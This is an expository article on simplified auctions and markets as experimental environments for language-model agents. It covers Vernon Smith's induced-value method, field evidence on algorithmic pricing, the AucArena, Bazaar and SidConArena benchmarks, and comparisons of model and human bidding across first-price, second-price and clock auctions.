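# Simplified auctions and markets as test environments for groups of AI agents

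## Why researchers build small artificial markets

A market environment for AI agents is a computer program in which AI systems buy, sell or bid under rules that a researcher has written. The agents are usually large language models, programs that learn from great quantities of text and can then hold a conversation or carry out a task step by step. At each step an agent receives a description of its situation, for instance what is for sale, what others have offered and how much money it has left, and chooses an action such as raising a bid or accepting a price. The environment checks the action against the rules, carries it out and records the result. Some environments hold a single auction of a few items, while others simulate a whole marketplace with search, conversation and payment. Researchers use them to study how groups of agents compete, bargain and collude. (Collusion is coordination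 among sellers, or among bidders, against the other side of the market.)

The method comes from experimental economics, which has studied people in small laboratory markets since the mid-twentieth century. Vernon Smith shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2002) credited him with setting standards for reliable laboratory experiments and with pioneering "wind-tunnel tests", in which researchers try out a new market design, such as one for deregulated electricity, in the laboratory before anyone adopts it. Researchers now have a practical reason to run similar trials with AI agents. By October 2026 a shopping agent could fill a cart with groceries and pay for them, and retailers were deciding whether to allow such agents, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

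### What field data leave out

Economists can also study software that already sets prices in real markets. German petrol retailing is a favourable case, because a disclosure rule makes stations' prices public and pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, still had to infer which stations had adopted the software, because they could not observe it directly. They looked for abrupt changes in how often each station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met that test. Adopters might also have differed from other stations in ways that the data did not record. The team therefore predicted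 each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices may subsidise such software.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, and only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40 percent. That pattern fits collusion fairly well. But Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that a higher margin does not by itself establish collusion, since software may be better at charging more to customers who will pay more. Developers disclose little about how their algorithms work, so it is hard to check. An earlier paper by the same team, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, gave the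 scarcity of information about firms' pricing technology as a key reason why evidence had been missing.

Auction records also don't show how bidders arrived at their bids. A bid depends on both what the item is worth to the bidder and the rule the bidder uses to turn that value into a bid. A bid of 6 might come from a bidder who values the item at 6 and offers all of it, or from one who values it at 10 and hopes to keep a profit of 4. It might also come from a software agent told by its owner to save money, or from an agent that misjudged its rivals. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the general problem for open ascending auctions with private values, meaning that the item's worth differs from bidder to bidder. If the economist doesn't specify the bidding rule, several combinations of a rule and a distribution of values produce exactly the same distribution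 of bids, so collecting more bids doesn't help to choose among them.

Economists can use extra assumptions to infer bidders' values from their bids, but only if those assumptions are true. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (2015) shows that such assumptions are necessary in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, even when bidders follow an equilibrium strategy. One assumption that helps is that the number of bidders varies independently of their values. This is doubtful in the field, where a desirable item attracts more bidders, but suits an experiment, where the researcher chooses the number. *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices* (2025) shows that economists cannot use first-price sale prices alone to infer both the cost of taking part and the value at which entering becomes worthwhile. They can infer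 that value if they also observe the cost, which an experimenter could set.

Researchers studying an AI agent in a real shop also can't see the agent's instructions or the shop's costs, because the agent's owner and the shop keep them private. A company may switch to a new model in the same week that a supplier raises prices or a rival closes. If the agent then behaves differently, any of these changes could be the cause, and researchers have no clean comparison to separate them.

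### Induced value

Smith's remedy was to assign the values himself, an idea he set out as induced value theory in *Experimental economics* (1976). A buyer might receive a card promising that the experimenter will pay $10 for one unit of an unnamed good that is otherwise worthless. If the buyer gets a unit from another participant for $7, the buyer keeps the $3 profit in cash. As long as the buyer prefers more money to less, which Smith called nonsatiation, the experimenter knows that the unit is worth exactly $10 to the buyer.

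A short derivation in Smith (1980), *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explains why the participant's own tastes drop out. Let R(q) be the money that the experimenter pays a buyer for q units, and let p be the market price. The buyer's profit is R(q) − pq, and the buyer's satisfaction is U(R(q) − pq), where U is some unknown function that rises with money. Satisfaction is greatest where its derivative with respect to q equals zero:

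[R′(q) − p] · U′ = 0

Since U′ is positive, the solution is R′(q) = p. The buyer should keep buying until the experimenter's payment for one more unit has fallen to the market price. U does not appear in this condition, so the experimenter can work out the buyer's demand without knowing how much the buyer cares about money, and can add up all the buyers' demands to get market demand. Sellers work the same way, with assigned costs in place of assigned payments. Smith answered the complaint that all this is artificial by saying that shares, bonds and money itself also get their value from the claims they give their holders.

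The method depends on certain conditions, and Smith gave the best-known statement of them in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy (2026) restates them in the course slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Participants must always prefer more of the reward to less (nonsatiation). Their rewards must depend on their actions in a way that they understand (saliency), so a flat fee for turning up does not count. The rewards must be large enough to outweigh the effort of the task and any other private motive (dominance). Participants should also know only their own payoffs (privacy), which keeps envy and generosity out of the results. Smith's fifth precept, parallelism, concerns whether results carry over to other settings. These conditions can fail when people find trading tiresome, enjoy winning for its own sake or care what others earn. Smith paid traders a commission of five cents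 per trade, partly to offset the effort.

With a language model, the researcher normally writes the assigned value into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and adds an instruction to maximise profit. Privacy is easy to ensure, because the program can show each agent only its own value. Nonsatiation is harder to ensure, because the model has no use for the money. The nearest human counterpart is an experiment in which participants act as if imaginary profits were real. Smith considered such role-playing useful but expected its results to depend more on the particular experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. The same caution seems right for language models. The researcher knows exactly what objective the agent received but has weaker grounds for believing that the agent's choices serve it.

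### A market with two buyers and two sellers

Once a researcher has assigned each trader's value or cost, they can calculate the best possible outcome. Suppose two buyers each want one unit of a good, which is worth 10 to one and 7 to the other, and two sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 4 and 8. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how the two sides divide it. The largest possible surplus here is 6, which the market achieves if the buyer who values the good at 10 trades with the seller whose cost is 4 and no one else trades. Allocative efficiency is the surplus the market achieves as a share of the largest surplus possible.

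| Trades that take place | Surplus | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buys from 4 | 6 | 100% |
| 7 buys from 4, and 10 buys from 8 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 83% |
| 10 buys from 4, and 7 buys from 8 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 83% |
| 7 buys from 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 buys from 8 | 2 | 33% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

The largest possible surplus is 6, and it takes a single trade to reach it. The outcome in the second row is worse, though it is easy to mistake for a better one because two units are sold and all four participants make a profit. This can happen if the buyer with a value of 7 gets to the cheaper seller early and pays 5.50, which leaves the other buyer to pay 9 to the seller whose cost is 8. The market loses a sixth of the possible surplus because the second unit costs 8 to supply and the extra buyer values a unit at only 7. An outsider with only the sales record would not see this loss. *Competitive Market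 Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) names this misallocation as one source of inefficiency, alongside profitable trades that never happen, as in the table's last row.

### Rules, quantities and objectives

Simple rules make such a calculation possible. In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), Smith divided a market into the "environment" (the participants' values), the "institution" (the messages they may send and the rules by which messages become contracts), and the "behavior" that results. AI researchers use "environment" more broadly, for the whole program, including both the values and the rules. An experimenter who fixes the values and the rules can then study the behavior. Smith added that designing experiments had forced him to think through the rules of an institution in detail. Somebody has to decide whether a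 buyer may withdraw a bid and who wins a tie before a program can run.

In the market of two buyers and two sellers, theory predicts a competitive price, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Any price between 7 and 8 qualifies, since only the buyer at 10 still wants a unit and only the seller at 4 will sell one. Traders will not necessarily reach a competitive price, although people came close in Smith's first market experiments, published in 1962. The prediction still gives researchers a reference point for measuring results, which more elaborate environments often lack. Struski and colleagues argue for a "clean experimental environment" for this reason. They consider the elaborate economic benchmarks for language models useful, but hard to interpret and often dependent on design choices that may not generalise.

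A single match between prediction and behaviour proves little, because an agent might settle on 7.50 by habit or luck. Researchers can guard against this by changing the number of items, the values or the costs, and checking whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. If a third seller with a cost of 5 joins the example, both buyers can trade profitably, the largest surplus rises from 6 to 8, and the competitive price falls to between 5 and 7. If only the seller with a cost of 8 remains, the price should rise to between 8 and 10. Agents that keep trading at 7.50 when the good becomes plentiful are not responding to scarcity.

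Smith used this kind of control on human traders to test economist Kenneth Arrow's theory, which implied that actual prices stay below the market-clearing price while demand grows steadily. After each trading period, Smith collected the buyers' cards and dealt out new ones with higher values, without telling anyone that demand had grown. In the first experiment, with 27 traders, only one of the fifteen contracts in the first three periods was above the competitive price, much as Arrow's theory implied. By the fifth period, only one contract was below it. A second experiment with 47 traders went the same way. Smith's explanation was that traders had come to expect rising prices, so sellers asked for more and buyers paid it. Both phases would look like one rising market on a chart of prices. Smith could tell them apart because he had set the values himself and therefore knew that the competitive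 price in the fifth period was $3.00.

An agent's bids are easier to interpret when the researcher has assigned its objective. For example, the buyer with a value of 10 might stop bidding at 6 and lose the unit to the buyer with a value of 7. A bid just over 7 would have won it, at a profit of almost 3. The agent has failed if it was told to maximise profit, but stopping early was reasonable if it was told to spend as little as possible. In the field, nobody outside the company would know which instruction applied. In an artificial market, the researcher wrote the instruction and can also give the agent an easier task, such as accepting or refusing a firm offer at 7. An agent that accepts the offer but loses the auction probably pursues profit and bids badly. One that refuses a certain profit of 3 may be pursuing some other goal, such as thrift.

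An agent may also have misread its instructions. Smith (2002) observed in *Method in Experiment* that every test of a theory also relies on auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions are clear, and that these tend to surface only when people discuss the finished research. A surprising result may be evidence against one of these hypotheses rather than against the theory. Assigning an agent an objective therefore narrows the possible explanations of its behaviour, but does not always leave only one.

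### Control and realism

An experimenter who builds a small artificial market gains internal validity but risks external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment shows that the factor the researcher varied caused the difference in the results. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the experiment. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called internal validity "the basic minimum", without which nobody can interpret an experiment, and considered the question of external validity "never completely answerable". They also wrote that the two are "frequently at odds". One threat to external validity they listed is that people may react to the experimental arrangements themselves, in ways that people outside the experiment would not. The counterpart for language models is test awareness, which occurs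 when a model recognises that it is in a test or simulation. A market with four traders and one nameless good may be easy to recognise as a test.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010) concluded in *Why a Trade-Off?* that no general rule connects internal validity, whether a result is sound inside the laboratory, with external validity, whether it holds in the world. They doubted the usual argument for a trade-off, which is that experimenters isolate a cause by shutting out the other factors that would act alongside it in the world. Many of the same methodologists also hold that internal validity is a prerequisite of external validity. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if we can learn nothing about the world from an unsound result, giving up soundness cannot make an experiment more relevant. In 2021, Jiménez-Buedo argued that the focus on these two terms draws attention away from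 construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it stands for. This matters for markets because a price above the competitive level might indicate collusion, or only that sellers bargain stubbornly and lose sales as a result.

Smith thought an experiment should be relevant to its purpose, whether or not it is lifelike. Existing environments for AI agents range from a sequential auction of ten items to a marketplace in which agents traded employees' real belongings, and they can help settle how much control a researcher must give up for realism. Free conversation and long lists of products may change how agents behave, and they make the best outcome harder to compute. But a researcher might still get a sound comparison of models in a market for real goods by assigning them to people at random, even if no one can calculate the largest surplus. If that works, researchers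 can make markets realistic while giving up less control than the textbook trade-off suggests.

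## AucArena: a sequential auction with adjustable items, budgets and goals

AucArena is a program in which language models bid against one another for a series of invented items. Chen, Yuan and colleagues introduced it in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2023) to test whether models can plan ahead and keep to a budget while rivals disrupt their plans. They revised it in 2024 with newer models. The items have names such as Widget A and Gizmo F, so models can't use what they have read about real prices. A researcher can change the items, their order of sale, and each bidder's budget and goal.

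### How an auction runs

The program sells the items one at a time in open ascending auctions. In the first round, every bidder either offers at least the item's starting price or withdraws. In later rounds, everyone except the current leader must raise the bid or withdraw. The last remaining bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders see all the bids but not each other's reasoning.

The auctioneer is ordinary code with fixed rules. It rejects any bid that exceeds the bidder's budget and any raise smaller than 10 percent of the item's starting price. After each sale it announces the item's true value, which is what the item would fetch on resale. This value is the same for every bidder, so economists would call it a common value.

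A bidder's profit is the true value of the items it wins minus the prices it pays:

U_i = Σ_j (v_j − p_j) · x_ij, subject to Σ_j p_j · x_ij ≤ B_i

Here v_j is the true value of item j, p_j is the winning bid, and B_i is bidder i's budget. The term x_ij is 1 if bidder i wins item j and 0 otherwise. Bidders pay nothing for losing bids, and unspent money doesn't count as profit. In a sample log, three bidders compete for three items, each with a starting price of $1,000 and a true value of $2,000. Two of the winners paid $1,500 and $1,200, for profits of $500 and $800. The third winner opened at $2,000 while its rivals were offering $1,100 and $1,200. They withdrew at once, so it paid the item's full value and made no profit.

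Each agent works through a cycle of four steps. Before the first sale, it looks over the items and its budget and writes a plan. When an item comes up, it gives its reasons and then bids or withdraws. After the sale, it updates its beliefs, a short record of its remaining budget, every bidder's profit so far and the winning bids. It then revises its plan for the remaining items. The record serves as the agent's memory because the models Chen and colleagues used could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, too few for the full history of an auction. Agents sometimes got the record wrong, for instance by miscalculating profits. The program counted these errors and corrected them so that the auction could continue.

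### Values, estimates and the winner's curse

Chen and colleagues made three simplifications to keep the results easy to interpret. An item's true value is always twice its starting price. Bidders don't know this value before the sale and instead receive an estimate that is 10 percent too high. Each plan must give every remaining item a priority score: 3 for a top priority, 2 for an item worth buying if the budget allows, and 1 for an item to give up if money is short. The scores turn a prose plan into numbers that researchers can compare with the agent's bids.

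The overestimate is meant to produce the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction loses money because it overestimated the item's value. For example, an item with a starting price of $1,000 is worth $2,000, but the bidders estimate its value at $2,200. A bidder that wins it at $2,100 expects to gain $100 but loses $100.

| Winning bid | Profit the bidder expects | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
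| $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| $1,500 | $700 | $500 |
| $2,000 | $200 | $0 |
| $2,100 | $100 | −$100 |
| $2,200 | $0 | −$200 |

If an item worth $2,000 is estimated at $2,200 and bidders raise by the minimum of $100, only the last two bids up to the estimate, $2,100 and $2,200, exceed the item's value. An agent could easily learn to avoid such bids, because the instructions warn that estimates may be too high or too low, and the auctioneer reveals the true value after every sale. After seeing this item's true value, the agent could divide all its later estimates by 1.1 to avoid overpaying.

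This is also a milder problem than the usual winner's curse, in which bidders hold separate estimates, some too high and some too low, and the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. A careful bidder allows for this by treating a win as a sign that its estimate was high. AucArena's bidders all make the same error by default, so they learn nothing new from winning. Sealed-bid auctions, covered in the next section, can be used to test the usual form.

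The default list has ten items, two at each starting price from $1,000 to $5,000. Their starting prices total $30,000 and their true values total $60,000. Three bidders compete, usually with $20,000 or $40,000 each. With $20,000, no bidder can afford the whole list even at starting prices, so each has to choose which items to pursue. With $40,000, a single bidder could buy everything at starting prices. The three together would then have $120,000, far more than the $66,000 they estimate the items to be worth, so they could bid every item above its value unless they chose to hold back.

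### How the models bid

The 2024 revision compared seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the small open model Mistral 7B. Chen and colleagues varied the budget and the order of the items to get six settings and ran each ten times. They rated the models with TrueSkill, a system that estimates players' skill from their finishing positions. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their ratings are outdated, but the patterns in their bidding are still useful for judging what the environment can detect.

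Changing the order of the items revealed differences in how the models planned. When items were sold from cheapest to most expensive, GPT-4 saved its money at first, while other models spent theirs sooner. When the most expensive items came first, most models bid eagerly on them, but GPT-4 skipped the earliest sales and saved its budget for the next three or four items. GPT-3.5 placed about the same number of bids on every item, whatever the order or budget, but it still did well sometimes. When each bidder had only $10,000, it made good profits on items starting at $4,000 because few of its rivals had money left by then.

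Known values also make some mistakes easy to spot. In one auction, GPT-3.5 had $15,000 left when an item came up with a starting price of $5,000 and an estimated value of $11,000. It withdrew, and its stated reason was that its budget was too small for a competitive bid. Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro sometimes gave high priority to items that the auctioneer had already sold.

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents followed their plans by measuring the rank correlation between an item's priority score and the number of bids the agent placed on it. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.37 with the scores in its opening plan and 0.63 with the scores it gave just before the item came up. For GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, the figures were 0.23 and 0.64. For GPT-3.5 they were 0.18 and 0.15, so its bids matched its revised plans no better than its original one. These correlations measure how consistently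 an agent followed its plan, not how good the plan was. The bidding prompt also contains the latest plan and an instruction to act on it, so GPT-4's advantage may come partly from following instructions well.

A separate experiment tested whether replanning helps by having three agents running on the same model compete for the same items. One went through the full cycle, one wrote a plan and never revised it, and one had no plan. The agent that kept revising its plan did best. A fixed plan was sometimes worse than none, especially with budgets of $40,000, when an agent without a plan could afford to bid on whatever came up. This comparison is more convincing than the correlations because the three agents differed only in their planning steps.

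Chen and colleagues also entered a bidder that used no language model and raised its bids by a simple fixed rule. It beat most of the models, and sometimes GPT-4. On their project page, *Auction Arena* (2023), they add that it did especially well when budgets were high. That makes sense because saving money for later matters little when everyone has plenty, so it is hard to improve on a bidder that raises by the minimum and stops at a sensible limit. Without this baseline, a reader might take GPT-4's high rating as evidence of sophisticated strategy.

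Four graduate students also played, each against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 with budgets of $20,000. When items were sold in ascending order of price, the students averaged about $10,900 in profit and GPT-4 Turbo $7,500. In descending order, the averages were $10,000 for the students and $8,300 for GPT-4 Turbo. In random order, GPT-4 Turbo did better, averaging $8,700 to the students' $7,200. Four players are too few to establish which is better. The profits suggest that the winner's curse hardly mattered in these games. The three bidders together made between $19,000 and $21,000 of the $30,000 possible at starting prices, so items must have sold for roughly a third more than their starting prices on average. A bidder loses money only by paying more than double the starting price.

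Researchers can also give bidders different goals. In auctions of 20 items, 16 starting at $1,000 and 4 at $5,000, Chen and colleagues told two agents to maximise profit and two to collect as many items as possible. As budgets rose to $30,000, the profit-seekers increasingly bought expensive items and the collectors bought cheap ones, a split that Chen and colleagues liken to species occupying different niches in an ecosystem. With only $10,000 each, the profit-seekers competed harder for cheap items, which gave the collectors a chance at more profitable ones.

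### Limits of the design

The niches are largely a result of the fixed ratio between value and price. At its starting price, every item in AucArena returns a dollar of profit for each dollar spent. A profit-seeker with $10,000 could make $10,000 from two $5,000 items or ten $1,000 items, so competing for cheap items on a small budget is not a mistake. When money is plentiful, profit is limited by the number of items for sale, and an expensive item offers up to $5,000 of profit, compared with up to $1,000 for a cheap one. An agent can work this out from the starting prices, without having to notice that an expensive item is a bad buy or a cheap one is a bargain. If some $5,000 items were worth only $6,000 and some $1,000 items were worth $4,000, the auction would distinguish agents that judge value from agents that go by price.

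The goal in the prompt also differs from the profit formula. Each agent's goal is the highest profit "compared to all other bidders", and TrueSkill likewise depends on rank. An agent with this goal can gain by bidding up the last item even if it doesn't want it, because a rival's loss improves its own position. An agent seeking only to maximize its own profit would have no reason to do so. Chen and colleagues consider it a weakness that GPT-4 Turbo didn't try to drain its opponents' budgets. Smith's privacy condition is meant to prevent such rivalry in experiments, but AucArena's agents keep a running record of everyone's profits.

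Bidding style raises a similar problem. GPT-4 mostly raised by small amounts, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B often raised by more than necessary. Chen and colleagues interpret the small raises as a cautious, rational strategy, but the prompt recommends opening near the starting price and increasing gradually, so GPT-4 may simply have been following that advice. Rewording the prompt would help check this, but the researchers lacked the money to test other versions rigorously.

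AucArena also corrects the agents' records before the next sale. Without this, an agent that believed it had $12,000 left when it had $4,000 would make plans it couldn't pay for, and one arithmetic error could spoil a test of planning. But because of the corrections, the results may overstate how well the agents would manage alone.

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, offer some evidence of how much record-keeping matters. They rebuilt AucArena and nine other tasks in a shared framework that lets a researcher change an agent's memory, tools or underlying model separately. In the auction, an agent without memory scored 38 percent lower than the agent designed for the task, on the same model. It also lacked that agent's instruction to put profit first, but this probably explains little of the gap, because an agent with memory but no such instruction scored only 8 percent lower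 than the designed agent.

### Re-running and extending the auction

Kuroki and colleagues also checked whether their version of AucArena behaves like the original. They collected 30 samples from each program, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite bidding against two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Gemini's average TrueSkill rating was 27.2 in the original and 26.2 in the rebuilt version. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 1.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin the researchers had set for treating the programs as equivalent.

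However, the margin was generous. The interval excludes zero, which suggests a small but real difference between the programs. TrueSkill normally starts every player at 25, so Gemini led a new player by only one or two points. The test is therefore decent evidence that the software works as intended, but it doesn't confirm the original ranking of models.

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed Bazaar, an auction in which agents have to discover values for themselves. The agent is a merchant that competes for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. Its sealed bid to each customer consists of a price and a product with three attributes, each at one of five levels. The customer takes the offer with the largest difference between value and price. The agent doesn't know what customers want, and after each round it learns only who won, with which product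 and at what price. Ahmed and colleagues criticise AucArena for relying on a rule-based opponent that bids in fixed increments. Their own three rule-based merchants instead adapt to results. Each starts with a margin of $3 over cost for every customer, raises it after winning that customer and lowers it after losing, down to a minimum of $1.

The researchers know every customer's preferences and every merchant's costs, so they can calculate the best possible bid. Suppose a customer values the top level of each of three attributes at $13, or $39 in total. Supplying all three costs the agent $27, ignoring a base cost that every merchant pays. Each rival specialises in one attribute, which it can supply for $4.80. With a $3 margin, the rival's offer leaves the customer 13 − 4.80 − 3 = $5.20 better off. The agent can therefore win with any margin below 39 − 27 − 5.20 = $6.80. If it asks for more,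 it loses the customer and forgoes almost $6.80. If it wins with a margin of $2, it forgoes almost $4.80. Ahmed and colleagues total these two losses separately, which shows whether an agent is failing to win customers or charging them too little.

The best of the eleven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, about 32 percent of what a merchant with full knowledge could have earned against the same rival bids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78 percent of auctions, compared with 68 percent for Opus, but charged less and earned $2,614. More reasoning before each bid changed the kind of mistake a model made. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned $266 with no extended reasoning, mainly because it lost customers it could have won. At a high reasoning setting, it earned $1,936, and most of its remaining losses came from charging too little.

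Ahmed and colleagues used bandit algorithms as baselines, which are programs that learn the best choices by trial and error, without using language. The best one, a version of Thompson Sampling, earned $1,426 and beat six of the eleven models in their basic configurations. It is a tougher baseline than AucArena's rule bidder because it learns during the game, as the models must.

Bazaar also tests what happens when an agent's knowledge goes out of date. Between rounds 31 and 40, without notice, half of the customers swap their preferences between two of the attributes, while the other half keep theirs as a control group. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest in the first 30 rounds, but their win rates with the affected customers ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its earlier peak. The models' notes show that they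 noticed the losses within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover had settled on a single new theory of what the customer wanted and kept making small adjustments to it. AucArena can't expose this weakness, because its items and their values never change during an auction. However, Bazaar puts only one language model in each market, so it can't show how several models affect each other.

AucArena also treats each item's value as independent of what else the bidder owns. Feng, Chen and He (2026) dropped that assumption in *SidConArena*, which adapts the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Each player has converters that turn some resources into others but lacks some of the inputs it needs, so players must trade. Each turn, players negotiate freely and make binding trades, then produce resources, then enter sealed-bid auctions for colonies and technologies. They bid with a resource called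 Ships. The highest bidder chooses first, and winners pay their full bids. A new technology is worth more to a player that can supply its inputs and has several turns left to use it.

When Feng and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other, stronger models generally did better. A tournament of 20 games between different models had broadly similar results. The game records also contain examples of poor bargaining. In one, an agent held a scarce resource that several others wanted and accepted the first reasonable offer without asking for more. Other agents made choices that looked sensible each turn but invested too little early on to score well at the end. These are selected examples, and Feng and colleagues don't report how common such behaviour was.

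They also found agents trading too much for Ships. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave three units of Industry, listed at 3 in the game's value table, for one Ship, listed at 1. This may well have been a bad trade, but Ships are the only money the auctions accept, and a player close to winning a productive technology might reasonably give more than the listed value for one. Finding the right price would mean working out how the rest of the game was likely to go, whereas in AucArena a single subtraction shows that a bidder who pays $2,100 for a $2,000 item has lost $100.

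## Sealed-bid and clock auctions: changing one rule at a time

When an auction sells a single item, economists can often calculate the best bid exactly. A researcher can then change one rule, work out how the best bid changes, and check whether the agents' bids change to match. Much of this work uses three formats. In a first-price auction, every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out.

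### The best bid under each rule

Suppose a bidder values the item at 60. In a second-price auction it should bid exactly 60, whatever it expects its rivals to do:

| Bid | Highest rival bid is 50 | Highest rival bid is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Loses, profit 0 | Loses, profit 0 |
| 60 | Wins, pays 50, profit 10 | Loses, profit 0 |
| 80 | Wins, pays 50, profit 10 | Wins, pays 70, loss of 10 |

The bid affects whether the bidder wins, but not the price it pays. If the item is worth 60 to the bidder, bidding 45 risks missing a profit, and bidding 80 adds only wins that cost more than 60. Economists call bidding one's value a dominant strategy here, because no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid. They call an auction with this property strategy-proof. When Google began selling advertising by auction, it incorrectly claimed that its format was strategy-proof, as the economist Shengwu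 Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

In a first-price auction, a bidder that offers its full value makes no profit even when it wins. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on its rivals. Suppose there are n bidders, every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and each rival bids the fraction (n−1)/n of its value. A bid of b then beats one rival with a probability proportional to b, and beats all n−1 of them with a probability proportional to b^(n−1). For a bidder with value v, the expected profit is therefore proportional to

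(v − b) · b^(n−1)

This is greatest when (n−1)(v − b) = b, which gives b = (n−1)/n · v. The bidder's best reply is the rule its rivals already use, so no bidder gains by departing from it. A bidder with a value of 60 should bid 40 if there are three bidders and 50 if there are six. The formula assumes that bidders care only about their average profit, not about risk.

In a clock auction, the bidder should stay until the price reaches 60. If everyone does this, the same bidder wins at the same price as in a second-price auction, apart from rounding. Yet people play the clock version much more accurately. Li (2017) offered an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. He called a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing.

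Suppose a bidder values the item at 60 and the clock stands at 50. Leaving earns the bidder 0, and staying until 60 earns at least 0, so it has no reason to leave. The comparison is harder with sealed bids, because a bid of 60 may lose and earn 0, while a bid of 55 may win against a rival bid of 10 and earn 50. To see that 60 is still the better choice, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

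### How the models' bids compare with people's

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, last revised September 2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran these auctions with five language models and compared the results with published experiments on people. They focused on three large models that answer without extended reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. In most auctions, three copies of one model bid against each other, each with its own assigned value and an instruction to maximise expected profit.

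The table gives the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretical one, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. "Independent" values are separate draws from 0 to 49. "Linked" values share a common component, so a bidder with a high value tends to face rivals with high values. Bidders learn when a rival leaves in an open clock auction, but not in a closed one. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.

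| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, linked values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, linked values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Open clock, linked values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

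GPT-5 mini has no clock results because it stated the best strategy outright instead of answering step by step. The figures for people are approximate because most published experiments report only summary statistics, so Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to those statistics to reconstruct individual bids. They use the human figures to compare directions and rankings, not sizes.

Most of the models err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with independent values, 67 percent of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6 percent were below. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2 percent, GPT-4o's were too low about four times in five and Gemini's were too low every time. Only Claude usually bid too high, as people do. GPT-4o also didn't improve with practice. Over 15 rounds of first-price auctions with feedback, its average error was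 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five.

The rankings of the formats by difficulty are closer. GPT-4o's ranking of the five formats matches the human ranking in eight of ten pairwise comparisons. Claude's and Gemini's also largely match it on the formats with enough data, while Llama's reverses it. Shah and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could help designers screen auction rules before testing them on people, but can't predict the size or direction of people's errors. The 2024 workshop version, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, made a stronger claim, reporting that the models shared many behavioural traits with human participants.

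Even the agreement on rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. In an auction with three bidders, a bidder that always offers 85 percent of its value would bid 15 percent too low under the second-price rule and 27.5 percent too high under the first-price rule. First-price auctions would appear harder for this bidder, even though it ignored the payment rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o behaves much like this, bidding on average 82 percent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in second-price ones.

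The clock comparison doesn't have this problem, because the bidder should act on its full value in both formats. GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 percent with sealed bids to less than 1 percent with either clock format. There is less evidence for Claude and Gemini, with 46 clock bids each.

### Separate estimates and closing times

Shah and colleagues tested the usual form of the winner's curse, which cannot arise in AucArena because its bidders share estimates. In their standard set-up, the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder's own estimate could be off by up to $20 in either direction. The highest of four estimates is too high by $12 on average, and the highest of seven by $15. Bidders should therefore be more cautious when there are more of them.

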